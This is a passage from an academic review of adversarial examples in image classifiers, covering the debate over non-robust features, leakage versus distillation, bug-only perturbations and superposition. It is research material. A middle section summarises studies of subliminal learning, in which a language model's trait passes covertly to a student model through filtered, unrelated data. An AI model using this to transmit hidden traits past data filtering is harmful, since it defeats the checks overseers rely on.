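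Some critics dispute this step, arguing that the new network may copy the source network's behaviour, which the attack encodes in the images through the choice of perturbation and label. They conclude that its accuracy need not come from features in the data. Engstrom and colleagues reply that, under their hypothesis, the new network should learn the features the source network uses. If those features didn't help to classify natural images, both networks would classify them badly.

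The patterns must also be non-robust, because perturbations that left the original class obvious to people were enough to reverse what the patterns indicate.

The last part of the inference is that standard networks use these patterns on ordinary images. The attack changed the source network's answers by changing the patterns, so the source was at least sensitive to them, but a network is also sensitive to its bugs. The new network, however, learned the patterns under standard training, even though the shapes would have fitted the labels just as well, and then used them to classify natural photographs. Ilyas and colleagues also cite earlier work by Saumya Jetley, Nicholas Lord and Philip Torr, who found patterns that mean nothing to people and can cause misclassification, but that networks need for ordinary classification.

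This reasoning counts against theories that treat adversarial examples purely as flaws in a fitted model. Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin proposed in 2016 that overfitting tilts the boundary between classes until it lies close to the data. Ilyas and colleagues reply that perturbations produced in this way wouldn't carry information that generalises to the target class. They see less conflict with the work of Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues, who described a problem where one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier but a robust one needs on the order of √d examples. Here d is the number of values in each input. Adversarial inputs in that problem generally can't replace examples of the other class, so it doesn't reproduce the relabelling result. But Ilyas and colleagues regard the need for more data as a natural consequence of their own hypothesis, because robust training leaves less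 usable information in each image.

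## Leakage and distillation as rival explanations

Ilyas and colleagues concluded from the relabelled images that standard attacks alter fragile patterns that predict the class. Two of the comments in *Distill* questioned whether such patterns are needed to explain the result. Gabriel Goh pointed out that the perturbations might contain faint traces of ordinary, robust features. Eric Wallace argued that the new network learns by copying the source network, whose behaviour determined which perturbation goes with which label.

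### How a robust feature can leak

Engstrom and colleagues accept that leakage can happen and illustrate it with a single feature f, which equals 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog. If an attack can change f by at most 0.1, f is robust, because no cat can fall below 0.9. The random-target procedure labels half of the cats and half of the dogs "cat" and the rest "dog". The attack then moves each image's value of f by 0.1 towards its new label.

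| Animal | New label | f before the attack | f after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | "cat" | 1 | 1.1 |
| Cat | "dog" | 1 | 0.9 |
| Dog | "cat" | −1 | −0.9 |
| Dog | "dog" | −1 | −1.1 |

Before the attack, f averages zero among both the images labelled "cat" and those labelled "dog". Afterwards the averages are 0.1 and −0.1. If y is +1 for the new label "cat" and −1 for "dog", then 𝔼[y·f(x)] has risen from 0 to 0.1, so a linear classifier trained on f alone will give it a small positive weight. Only the sign of the weight matters on unmodified images, so the classifier gets every ordinary cat and dog right, even though it was trained on mislabelled images and uses no fragile feature.

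The trace can be much fainter than this and still work. With random labels, the chance correlation in a dataset of n images is about 1/√n, or 0.0045 for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. A trace of 0.1 is more than twenty times as large. In real pictures the leaked feature might be a colour. Nakkiran suggests that an attack that pushes a picture of a dog towards "airplane" would tend to make it bluer, since airplanes usually appear against a blue background.

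Fixed targets prevent this leakage. Every cat now has the label "dog" and an f of 0.9, every dog has the label "cat" and an f of −0.9, and 𝔼[y·f(x)] is −0.9. With two classes, every robust feature points to the wrong label. With ten classes the argument is looser, because classes share visible features. For example, the fixed order gives ships the label "truck", and a feature that ships and trucks share could point to the right class. Whether that happens often enough to matter has to be tested experimentally.

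### Goh's measurement

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how well a classifier performs on ordinary CIFAR-10 images when it is trained on the relabelled ones using only robust features. He needed features whose robustness he could prove, so he trained a robust linear model on CIFAR-10 and used its ten outputs, one per class. Each output is a weighted sum of pixel values, so the formula for linear features gives its exact usefulness under attack.

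The 2019 definitions cover only two classes, so Goh proposed two ways to extend them, both with an L2 budget of 0.25. Under the first, a feature is robust if, for at least one class, no permitted attack can make its average correlation with that class negative. Under the second, a feature is robust if it comes from a model whose predictions on at least 80% of test images stay the same under any attack within the budget. His ten features satisfy both definitions. He then trained a linear classifier on these features for each relabelled dataset.

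| Training images | Accuracy from ten robust features | Accuracy of the network in the original experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Random-target | 23.5% | 63.3% |
| Fixed-target | 6.8% | 43.7% |

Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, which makes leakage look smaller than it is. He seems to have taken the 88% from the wrong column, since it matches the random-target result of Ilyas and colleagues on Restricted ImageNet (87.9%), while his features and test images come from CIFAR-10. The network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 63.3%, so the ten linear features reach 37% of it, not the 27% implied by the comparison with 88%. After subtracting the 10% expected from guessing, they account for 13.5 of 53.3 points, or about a quarter. In a footnote, Ilyas and colleagues describe the accuracy available from leakage as small, which is generous to their experiment.

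The true amount could be higher. Goh calls his figure a weak lower bound because nonlinear features from a robust deep network might extract more.

But the test measures what a classifier could learn from leaked features alone, and the original network could also learn from the fragile patterns. The two-coordinate example shows how much this can matter. Under the same attack on the standard classifier as before, coordinate 1, the robust one, moves only a tenth as far towards the random target as coordinate 2. A classifier trained only on coordinate 1 would still learn the right sign from enough data and reach its usual 84% on unmodified inputs. The best linear classifier on both coordinates, however, has weights of about −1.6 and 33. It gives coordinate 1 the wrong sign because coordinate 1 mostly reveals the original class, and knowing that class helps to isolate the part of coordinate 2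 that the attack added. This classifier therefore doesn't use the leakage, even though it is available. Nobody has measured how much the ResNet-50 in the original experiment used it.

On the fixed-target images, Goh's classifier did worse than guessing, which he describes as negative leakage. This result agrees with the 5.8% that Ilyas and colleagues got from a robust source network, so features shared between classes don't save the leakage explanation. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the 43.7%. Leakage therefore weakens the 63.3% as evidence but not the 43.7%.

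### Wrong labels from a trained model

Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, used three experiments to argue that training on the relabelled datasets is an indirect form of distillation, and that the effect doesn't require perturbations.

In the main experiment, he trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. He ran this network on all 50,000 training images, replaced their labels with its predictions, and threw away every image it had classified correctly. That left 18,768 unmodified images, all with wrong labels. A new ResNet-18, trained on these alone from random starting weights, reached 49.7% on the ordinary test set.

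Wallace's student network can learn from the teacher's mistakes because they follow a pattern. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that a moderately accurate model might associate green backgrounds with frogs, and so label a horse in a field "frog". A student that sees many such pictures learns that green goes with "frog", which is often true. People can see the green background and a small perturbation wouldn't remove it, so this experiment provides no evidence for fragile features. It also doesn't show that the original experiment worked the same way. Wallace's teacher labeled each image based on its content, so the choice of label carries the information. Ilyas and colleagues chose each label in advance, at random or by a fixed rule, and then altered the image to match, so the information has to be in the alteration.

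In another experiment, Wallace trained a small network to 99.1% accuracy on the MNIST digits and had it label the clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST, so that a dress might become an "8". A new network trained only on these labelled clothing pictures recognised 91.0% of real handwritten digits. When he rescaled the clothing pictures to the average brightness and contrast of MNIST, accuracy rose to 94.5%.

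His third experiment uses data with no predictive features. He placed 32 points at random in a square, gave each a random label from two classes, and trained a small network until it classified all 32 correctly. He then made adversarial examples within an L∞ distance of 0.12 and trained a new network on them with the wrong labels. The new network classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly, and random guessing would do at least that well about 1% of the time. Since position doesn't predict label here, the new network can only have learned the boundary that the first network had memorised. One run on 32 points is weak evidence, but Kumano and colleagues later found the same effect on a larger scale with random noise and random labels.

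These two cases of memorisation differ from the CIFAR-10 experiments in how the researchers scored the student. Wallace scored it on points that the teacher had been trained on. No model could beat guessing on fresh points with random labels. The 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes from test images that neither network saw in training, so whatever the student copied must also work on new photographs.

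### What the reply settles

Engstrom and colleagues answer that their results hold when the student and the source have different architectures, so the student can't be copying weights. It can still copy the features that the source network uses, which they call "feature distillation" and say is exactly their hypothesis. They add that ordinary training could be seen as distilling the people who labelled the photographs.

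They also argue that labels agreeing with a model are not enough to recover it. The VC dimension of a family of classifiers is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Singling out one classifier in the family takes at least that many labelled points. A linear classifier has few parameters and a low VC dimension, but a neural network's VC dimension exceeds the size of its training set. Smitha Milli and colleagues, for instance, couldn't reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random Gaussian inputs.

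The counting argument is the weaker part of the reply because it concerns the worst case, in which any classifier in the family is as likely as any other. Networks trained in the usual way favour some solutions over others. In Wallace's experiment, a network trained only on clothing images labelled by a digit classifier recovered most of that classifier's accuracy on digits. A better answer is Nakkiran's dataset, whose labels also agree with the source network but from which a new network learns almost nothing about the real classes. Agreement with the source therefore can't be the whole explanation for why networks learn the real classes from the original dataset.

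A distillation account of the fixed-target images still requires fragile, predictive patterns. When the source network was robust, the student learned the shifted labels instead. Distillation explains how information gets from the source network into the images, but not why that information is useful on new photographs, which the hypothesis is meant to explain.

The remaining disagreement is about the word "feature". In the 2019 definitions, any function of the input is a feature, including the source network's own score for a class. That score predicts the label on natural images and an attack can reverse it, so it is a useful non-robust feature. A student that copies it has learned a non-robust feature, and the two accounts can't be distinguished. They differ if a feature has to be a pattern in the data that any network could find. Each relabelled dataset comes from a single source network,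 so the experiment shows that other networks can learn that network's fragile behaviour and that it generalises, but not that they would have learned the same patterns from natural images. Testing that requires comparing networks trained independently.

### Copying things that are not in the data

Research on distillation since 2019 has made Wallace's general point stronger. In its usual form, the student trains on soft labels, which are the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every class. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how evenly the probabilities are spread:

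$$\sigma_\tau(z)_k = \frac{e^{z_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

where z lists the teacher's scores. As τ approaches zero, the soft label turns into an ordinary label for one class.

Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, trained teachers on random inputs with random labels, which the teachers could only memorise. They trained students on the teachers' soft labels for some of these inputs and tested them on the rest. In a small three-class case, students got about 50% of the unseen memorised labels right, against about 30% for students trained on the class labels alone. In a larger test, a GPT-2 teacher memorised 6,000 random number sequences, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes. A student trained on soft labels for 80% of the sequences gave the memorised class for 65.2% of the rest, against 0.1% expected by chance.

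With a two-class linear classifier, the student can recover the teacher's weights by solving linear equations. A teacher with d = 1,600 weights can memorise random labels for up to nearly 3,200 points. Suppose it memorises 2,400 and the student sees its exact scores on 80% of them. Those 1,920 scores give 1,920 linear equations in 1,600 unknowns, so the student can solve for the weights and label the remaining 480 points correctly. Networks with a hidden layer are harder to recover, as Engstrom and colleagues expected. Students of such networks sometimes memorised the soft labels instead, which still gave them part of the unseen information, and they matched the teacher completely only when they had enough examples.

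Leakage through soft labels depends strongly on temperature. With τ at 0.1, where soft labels are nearly the same as ordinary ones, a student's performance on a structured task no longer depended on its teacher. Ilyas and colleagues used ordinary labels, which suggests that the labels passed on little information about the source network. But each perturbation consists of 3,072 numbers determined by that network's gradient, so it can carry far more information than a class label.

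In a 2025 study of subliminal learning, Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a language model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write unrelated text, such as lists of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the lists. The copy also came to prefer owls.

Their explanation relies on the two models starting from the same weights θ₀. Suppose the teacher's training moved its weights by a small amount Δ. To a first approximation, the teacher's output on any input x now differs from the student's by J(x)Δ, where J(x) holds the slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ, and

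$$\Delta^\top J^\top J\,\Delta = \|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step never points against the teacher's, whatever the input x. If the teacher was learning to read digits, imitating it on pure noise moves the student slightly towards reading digits.

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether this holds beyond one step. They gave a digit classifier three extra outputs that stand for no class, then trained a student with the same starting weights to match only those outputs on noise images. Without training on digits or class scores, the student averaged 55.3% on the MNIST test set over 100 runs, with individual runs between 26% and 76%. The gradients for imitation and digit classification were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the cosine was positive on 78% of steps. When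 they removed the shared component at each step, accuracy fell to 10.1%, but the student matched the three outputs just as well.

Subliminal learning is distillation with no features in the training data, but it requires the student and teacher to start from the same or nearly the same weights. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that the number lists reflect accidental connections in the teacher's weights, which only a model with the same connections can link to the trait. As evidence, they added random noise to the weights of a shared starting model, and the transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama. A review, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), reports that subliminal learning does not appear when the two models come from different reference models. Ilyas and colleagues trained their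 students on the relabelled CIFAR-10 images from scratch, in five architectures, so the students could not have learned this way. Engstrom and colleagues had also ruled out this kind of copying in weight space for their own experiments.

There may be exceptions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) mentions recent work in which traits passed between different models when the queries covered a broad range of meanings. Those traits may have passed through content that both models understand, which would be more like learning shared features. Related models can also pass on a wide range of traits and skills. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) taught a teacher to predict the outputs of a small network with random weights, a skill that no natural text could contain. A student trained on the teacher's unrelated text acquired much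 of that skill.

Results in language models are much less stable than the relabelling effect in images, which has survived changes of dataset, architecture and attack. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning in open-weight models depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to a model's frozen weights. The effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also weakened or disappeared if the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, changed between training and testing. They saw no transfer in Llama 3.1, where Hadley and Gultepe reported that students chose the teacher's animal almost every time.

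## Adversarial examples that carry no predictive features

The dataset that provides evidence against pure copying uses perturbations that Nakkiran built to fool a single CIFAR-10 network. They fool that network almost every time but rarely fool any other. They are bugs in the 2019 paper's sense, and he could make one for nearly every image.

### Fooling one network but not ten others

PGD follows the gradient towards the target class wherever it leads. Part of that gradient may point along patterns typical of the class, such as the blue sky behind an airplane, and part along quirks of the network under attack. Nakkiran wanted only the quirks. He trained a ResNet-18, called f, as the network to attack, and ten more ResNet-18s from different random starting weights. For an image x with true class y and target class t, he then searched within the budget for a perturbed image that minimises

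$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

The first term falls as f becomes confident in the wrong class. The second stays low only while the ten other networks still predict the true class. Other networks trained on the same photographs should also have learned any pattern that really predicts "frog", so adding such a pattern to a picture of a dog would shift their predictions and raise the second term. A pattern that exploits a quirk of f alone does not affect their predictions, so the second term stays low.

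Suppose the two-coordinate example has a third coordinate that is unrelated to the class and has a natural spread of only 0.01. Training has left f with weights of 1, 10 and 5 on the three coordinates, and the other networks with weights of 1, 10 and 0. On natural inputs f is still right 92% of the time. Its average score for the correct class is 2, so moving the third coordinate by 0.4 reverses its answer on a typical input without affecting any other network. PGD on f alone would mostly move the second coordinate, which has the largest weight and does predict the class.

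The ten networks start out confident in the true class, so the second term is nearly flat and has little effect until their confidence drops. Nakkiran also tried subtracting the ten networks' average gradient towards the target class from f's gradient, which removes the shared part from the first step. He reports that this works well for small budgets, but the loss above is easier to optimise at larger ones.

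The second term also rewards anything that raises the ten networks' confidence in "dog", so a finished perturbation could contain some frog patterns offset by extra dog patterns. The method guarantees only that the perturbation carries little net evidence for "frog" as measured by the ten networks, not that it contains no frog features. Crawford and colleagues also warn that some non-robust features may leak into such perturbations and be hard to remove completely.

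### Transfer and relabelled training

Nakkiran used ten steps for every attack, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 or an L2 budget of 2.5. He tested each perturbation on a newly trained ResNet-18 that he had not used in the optimisation, and counted a transfer only if this network predicted the target class.

| Attack | Success on f | Success on a new network |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's method, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% |
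| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's method, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% |

The attack is designed not to fool the ten networks in the ensemble, so their resistance is to be expected. The new network's resistance is better evidence, and it suggests that the perturbations exploit something peculiar to f. Engstrom and colleagues took this result as support for their view that transfer depends on shared features.

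He then repeated the fixed-target experiment. The table shows his results, from a ResNet-18 source, alongside those Ilyas and colleagues got from a ResNet-50.

| Source network and attack | Budget | Accuracy, correct labels | Accuracy, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, PGD | L2 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| ResNet-18, PGD | L2 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| ResNet-18, PGD | L∞ 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
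| ResNet-18, Nakkiran's method | L2 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| ResNet-18, Nakkiran's method | L∞ 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |

With Nakkiran's perturbations, the new network learned the shifted labels from the visible shapes. The original experiment had a similar result when the source network was robust, but for a different reason. Attacks seldom changed the robust network's predictions, whereas Nakkiran's perturbations fooled their source network almost every time.

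### Whether networks prefer fragile patterns

Engstrom and colleagues compared the 43.7% with the 16.2% and concluded that the new network relied more on fragile patterns than on visible shapes. Nakkiran's PGD runs don't show that gap. Under the L2 budget the two figures differ by six points, and under the L∞ budget the network predicted the next class far more often than the true one.

Ilyas et al. replied to Nakkiran that if PGD leaked only a little of the target class into each image, the new network would still rely mostly on the shapes. The network in Nakkiran's L∞ run did this, but their reply cited only their own figures.

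The two studies differ in too many ways to say why their results differ. Nakkiran's L2 budget was five times as large, which should have made the added patterns stronger, yet accuracy on correct labels fell by ten points. His attack's ten steps of 0.5 could cover only twice its budget, while the original attack's steps could cover twenty times its budget, so his search may have been less thorough. Architecture may also matter, as it did among the five networks in the original paper.

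This comparison is consistent with the existence of useful fragile patterns. With the same budgets and the same kind of source network, a new network trained on PGD images classified 24% to 33% of ordinary pictures correctly, while one trained on Nakkiran's images classified fewer than 3% correctly. The stronger claim, that networks rely more on fragile patterns than robust ones when both fit the labels, holds for the original setup but has no general support. Which kind a network relies on more seems to depend on the norm, the budget, the attack and the architecture.

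### Black and white squares

Nakkiran's other example is his set of nearly all-white and nearly all-black squares, which in his view has no fragile direction. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 picture and has the form

$$x = s\,(y\,\mathbf{1} + u)$$

Here y is the label, +1 or −1, **1** is an image with every value equal to 1, and u is independent noise between −0.1 and 0.1 added to each value. The factor s is −1 for 10% of the images and +1 for the rest. When s is −1, a white image turns black or a black one white, so its label is wrong.

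Every value in a white image lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and every value in a black image lies between −1.1 and −0.9. A classifier that takes the sign of the sum of the values is therefore correct even if an attacker changes every value by almost 0.9. Nakkiran's network, which misclassified images after a change of 0.01, was a ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones.

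A network that fits the wrong labels must lose some robustness. Any two white images differ by at most 0.2 in each value, and about 500 white training images are labelled "black". A network that has memorised even one of those labels therefore outputs "black" somewhere within 0.2 of every white image. Memorising label noise cuts the best possible robustness from 0.9 to 0.2, and Nakkiran's network was twenty times less robust than that.

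His explanation is that training finds the right boundary first and distorts it later. A network stopped after one pass through the data was robust. To fit the remaining 10% of labels, the network has to give different answers to nearly identical images, so its output has to change very steeply with its input. This requires both wrong labels and pixel noise. If every label were correct, the network could fit them all without distorting the boundary. Without pixel noise, all white images would be identical, so no network could give some of them a different answer.

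Engstrom and colleagues called the squares a "neat real-world demonstration" that overfitting can cause adversarial examples, although the dataset is artificial. They repeated that fixing such bugs would not eliminate adversarial examples as long as some come from features. The squares show one way bugs can arise, but the bugs that Nakkiran found in CIFAR-10 networks may have a different cause, such as superposition.

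### How often ordinary attacks use bugs

Nakkiran's success rate of about 99% means that nearly every image has a bug within his perturbation budgets. Crawford and colleagues examined how often a standard attack produces one, using their score for whether a perturbation also affects independently trained networks. The table counts successful attacks with a score below 0.1 as bugs. It covers two ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10, one with standard training and one with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights whose loss stays low even when the weights change slightly.

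| L∞ budget | Standard: robust accuracy | Standard: bugs among successful attacks | SAM: robust accuracy | SAM: bugs among successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

With a perturbation budget of 8/255, which Nakkiran also used, PGD almost never produces a bug, though his method finds one for 98.6% of images. So a typical image has both a bug and a predictive pattern within that budget, and PGD finds the predictive one. Crawford and colleagues find this intuitive, because predictive features shape the loss throughout training and so dominate the gradient that the attack follows. At 1/255, most predictive patterns are outside the budget, and most of PGD's successes are bugs.

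SAM partially tests the claim that fixing bugs won't be enough. It removes more than half of the bugs at the small budgets and raises robust accuracy by about 13 points at 1/255, but it gains nothing at 5/255. SAM leaves predictive features as fragile as before, so a slightly larger budget defeats it. The smallest perturbation found to alter these features, using gradients from the independent networks and checking success on the network under attack, had an average L∞ size of 0.013, or about 3/255, for both the standard and the SAM network, against 0.051 for an adversarially trained one. SAM reduced bugs even more on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, where their share at 3/255 fell from 34.7% to 0.2%.

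Adversarial training doesn't remove every bug either. At 8/255, the perturbation budget used in training, 36.6% of the successful attacks on the robust CIFAR-10 network scored as bugs. This share is larger than the standard network's only because the robust network's predictive patterns are much harder to alter. Attacks on the robust network succeed far less often overall, and at 32/255 the share of bugs falls to 3.5%.

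Bugs are also easy to disrupt. Crawford and colleagues made perturbations with Nakkiran's method at 16/255, then applied the flips, crops, slight rotations and colour changes used in training. The network returned to the true class for 85.7% of these images, but kept the attacker's class for 95.1% of ordinary PGD images. The loss around a bug has a sharp minimum, so a small move in almost any direction leaves it. The attacks were not designed to withstand the random changes, and ones that were might do better.

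*Robust Transferable Feature Extractors* (2022) uses the distinction in a defence. It describes a component that processes images before they reach pretrained classifiers. The training method reverses Nakkiran's objective and searches for perturbations that raise the loss of every network in an ensemble, so that the component isn't trained to resist the quirks of a single network.

### The dimpled manifold

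*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, by Adi Shamir, Odelia Melamed and Oriel BenShmuel, treats adversarial examples without predictive features as the normal case. In its account, training has two phases. In a fast clinging phase, the decision boundary moves close to the thin sheet on which natural images lie. In a slower dimpling phase, the boundary bends slightly to put each training image on the correct side. Because the network isn't tested away from the sheet, it can develop steep gradients there, which let it separate the classes with very shallow dimples. A perturbation off the sheet looks like noise because it is nearly at right angles to any direction that leads to real images of the target class.

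As evidence, Shamir and colleagues approximated the sheet with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it. They then split PGD perturbations into parts along and perpendicular to the sheet. In their examples, the perpendicular part alone almost reversed the network's output. The part along the sheet was small and barely affected the output, but it made visual sense. For instance, it turned the ground under an airplane blue, like the sea around a ship. They also trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and found that the average distance from test images to the boundary shrank during the first few passes through the data and then stopped shrinking, as expected from the two phases.

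If real images lay exactly on the autoencoder's sheet, height above it could not predict the class, and every off-sheet perturbation would be a bug. But an autoencoder compresses images mainly by discarding fine detail, which is where faint predictive textures would be. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer showed in their *Distill* comment that models can classify images from fine, high-frequency detail alone, so a perturbation that leaves the sheet may still follow a pattern in real photographs. Shamir and colleagues call the two accounts complementary and associate the off-sheet directions with non-robust features.

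The dimpled model's explanation of the relabelling result requires only that the attack push images across the first network's boundary. Nakkiran's perturbations also do that, but his new network learned the wrong classes. The model could explain this difference if his perturbations left the sheet in directions that vary from image to image, while PGD's followed shared directions. It would then have to explain why different networks share those directions, and the paper that proposed the model lists the transfer of adversarial examples between networks as its main open problem.

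Other researchers dispute the premise that attacks leave the sheet. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) approximates the sheet in two ways, one using a generative model, and reports that attacks confined to it succeeded more often than attacks off it. By contrast, Shamir and colleagues had found that attacks confined to their approximation of the sheet needed much larger changes. Both results depend on how well the approximation matches the real set of natural images, which nobody can measure directly.

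*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives a more recent geometric account of why adversarial examples lie so close to natural images, without assuming that natural images lie on a sheet. On CIFAR-10, the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class has about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, and it includes images that look like pure noise to people. A simplified case, in which the set is a flat surface at a random angle through a point some distance from an image, shows why the dimension matters. If the surface has 3,060 dimensions, its nearest point to the image is typically only a sixteenth of that distance away, whereas with 20 dimensions the nearest point is almost as far away as the original point.

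This gives us reason to expect bugs, since most of such a region looks nothing like a photograph of the class. But the region can extend both along faint patterns that predict the class and along directions that predict nothing, so we can't tell from its dimension alone which of them an attack has used.

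## Evidence from inside networks

Nakkiran's perturbations show that networks have weaknesses unrelated to any pattern that predicts the class, but not where those weaknesses come from. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) suggested one source in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They work on interpretability, the study of what the parts of a trained network represent, and trained small networks that store more features than they have dimensions. They call this superposition.

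### How features come to overlap

A layer with m neurons outputs m numbers, which we can picture as a point in m-dimensional space. Interpretability researchers often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in that space. If an input contains feature i at strength aᵢ, the layer's output h is the sum of the directions vᵢ multiplied by their strengths. When each direction has length 1, the network can read off the strength of feature j by projecting h onto vⱼ:

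$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

The sum on the right is interference, meaning that activating one feature partly activates others. It disappears if all the directions are at right angles, but an m-dimensional space has room for only m such directions. It has room for far more that are nearly at right angles. If each feature appears in only a few inputs, few are active at once and the interference on natural data stays small. The network then gains more from the extra features than it loses to interference.

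An attacker isn't limited to natural combinations of features. The following example uses three directions in two dimensions, an arrangement taken from Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Suppose an input consists of three numbers, the evidence for "cat", "dog" and "frog", and the true class is whichever has the most evidence. The network gives "cat" the direction (1, 0), "dog" the direction (0, 1) and "frog" the direction (0.71, −0.71). The "frog" direction overlaps with both of the others, so the scores are:

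- cat score = cat evidence + 0.71 × frog evidence
- dog score = dog evidence − 0.71 × frog evidence
- frog score = frog evidence + 0.71 × (cat evidence − dog evidence)

| | Cat | Dog | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original evidence | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Original scores | 0.80 | 1.00 | −0.14 |
| Evidence after attack | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.085 |
| Scores after attack | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.03 |

The attack has an L2 size of 0.12. The true class is still "dog", which has the most evidence, but the network now outputs "cat". The attack changes the frog evidence most, although that evidence is irrelevant to whether the animal is a cat. With a third dimension, the network could give each class its own direction. The scores would then equal the evidence, and an attacker could change the output only by changing the true class.

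### Toy networks

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on networks that compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. They controlled superposition by varying sparsity, because networks pack in more features when each one appears rarely. Under attacks of up to 10% of the average input size, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They point out that more data might not help, since superposition is the best solution for sparse data even when the data are unlimited. Interference differs in this way from the bugs in Nakkiran's black and white squares, which came from memorising wrong labels.

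Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis extended this experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions in 30 networks with different sparsity levels, and again found that vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. To test the reverse direction, they trained on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs, which lowered both vulnerability and superposition. In the pair of networks whose overlaps they plotted, average interference was about twice as high in the non-robust network as in the robust one.

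Robust networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the features also matters. The cat, dog and frog example supports this. If the frog direction were (0.71, 0.71), adding frog evidence would raise the cat and dog scores equally and so would not help an attacker turn "dog" into "cat".

Stevinson and colleagues used a larger version of the same classification task, in which they could recompute the true class after every attack. When the number of dimensions equalled the number of classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any budget they tested. In networks with two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight. The attacks also had the predicted form. For an attack from class j to class k, the best change to input coordinate i is

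$$\delta_i \propto v_i^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

where vᵢ is the direction in which the network stores coordinate i, and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions from which it reads the two class scores. PGD perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, compared with zero for random directions.

The same formula can explain why attacks transfer between networks. Rotating all the directions together leaves every overlap unchanged, so two networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation have the same best attack. Stevinson and colleagues varied the training data to see when networks learn the same arrangement. When features were independent, networks trained from different random starts arranged them differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When features occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When each class tended to occur with its neighbours in a fixed cycle, almost every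 network learned the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

Networks trained on independent features learned the same classes, yet attacks on one rarely fooled another. So in this task, transfer requires networks not only to share features but also to overlap them in the same way. This doesn't refute Ilyas and colleagues' explanation of transfer, because the task has no features that are fragile in themselves. Altering a fragile feature could mislead two networks however they stored it.

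*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, a preprint by Adam Elimadi, proposes that the two accounts are connected because adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, leaving fewer to pack together. To test this, he gave Gorton and Lewis's toy network 100 features, with 30 scaled up by a factor of 6 and 70 scaled down to 0.2, and labelled the small ones non-robust. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70 features at all four sparsity levels he reports. The standard network kept all 100 at the two highest sparsity levels.

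The experiment's design made it very likely that adversarial training would discard the small features. Elimadi set the attack budget to 10% of the average input size, which is about 0.9 or more, over four times the largest value a small feature can take. Dropping a small feature also adds only 1/900 as much to the squared error as dropping a large one. The network reconstructs its input and has no labels to predict, so "non-robust" here only means small, and Elimadi accepts that his setting is an approximation. His interference measurements are hard to interpret because the printed formula compares hidden units, not features, with each other. The experiment is a plausible illustration of the link, but it doesn't show that image classifiers work this way.

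### Image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They inserted a narrow layer before the final classifier and varied its width. For each successful attack, they used the class directions to predict how much the perturbation would push towards or away from every class except the original and the target. For example, an attack that changed the model's prediction from "truck" to "car" also pushed away from "horse" and towards "ship". The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 2/255.

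| Dimensions before the classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correlation between predicted and measured effects |
|---|---|---|---|
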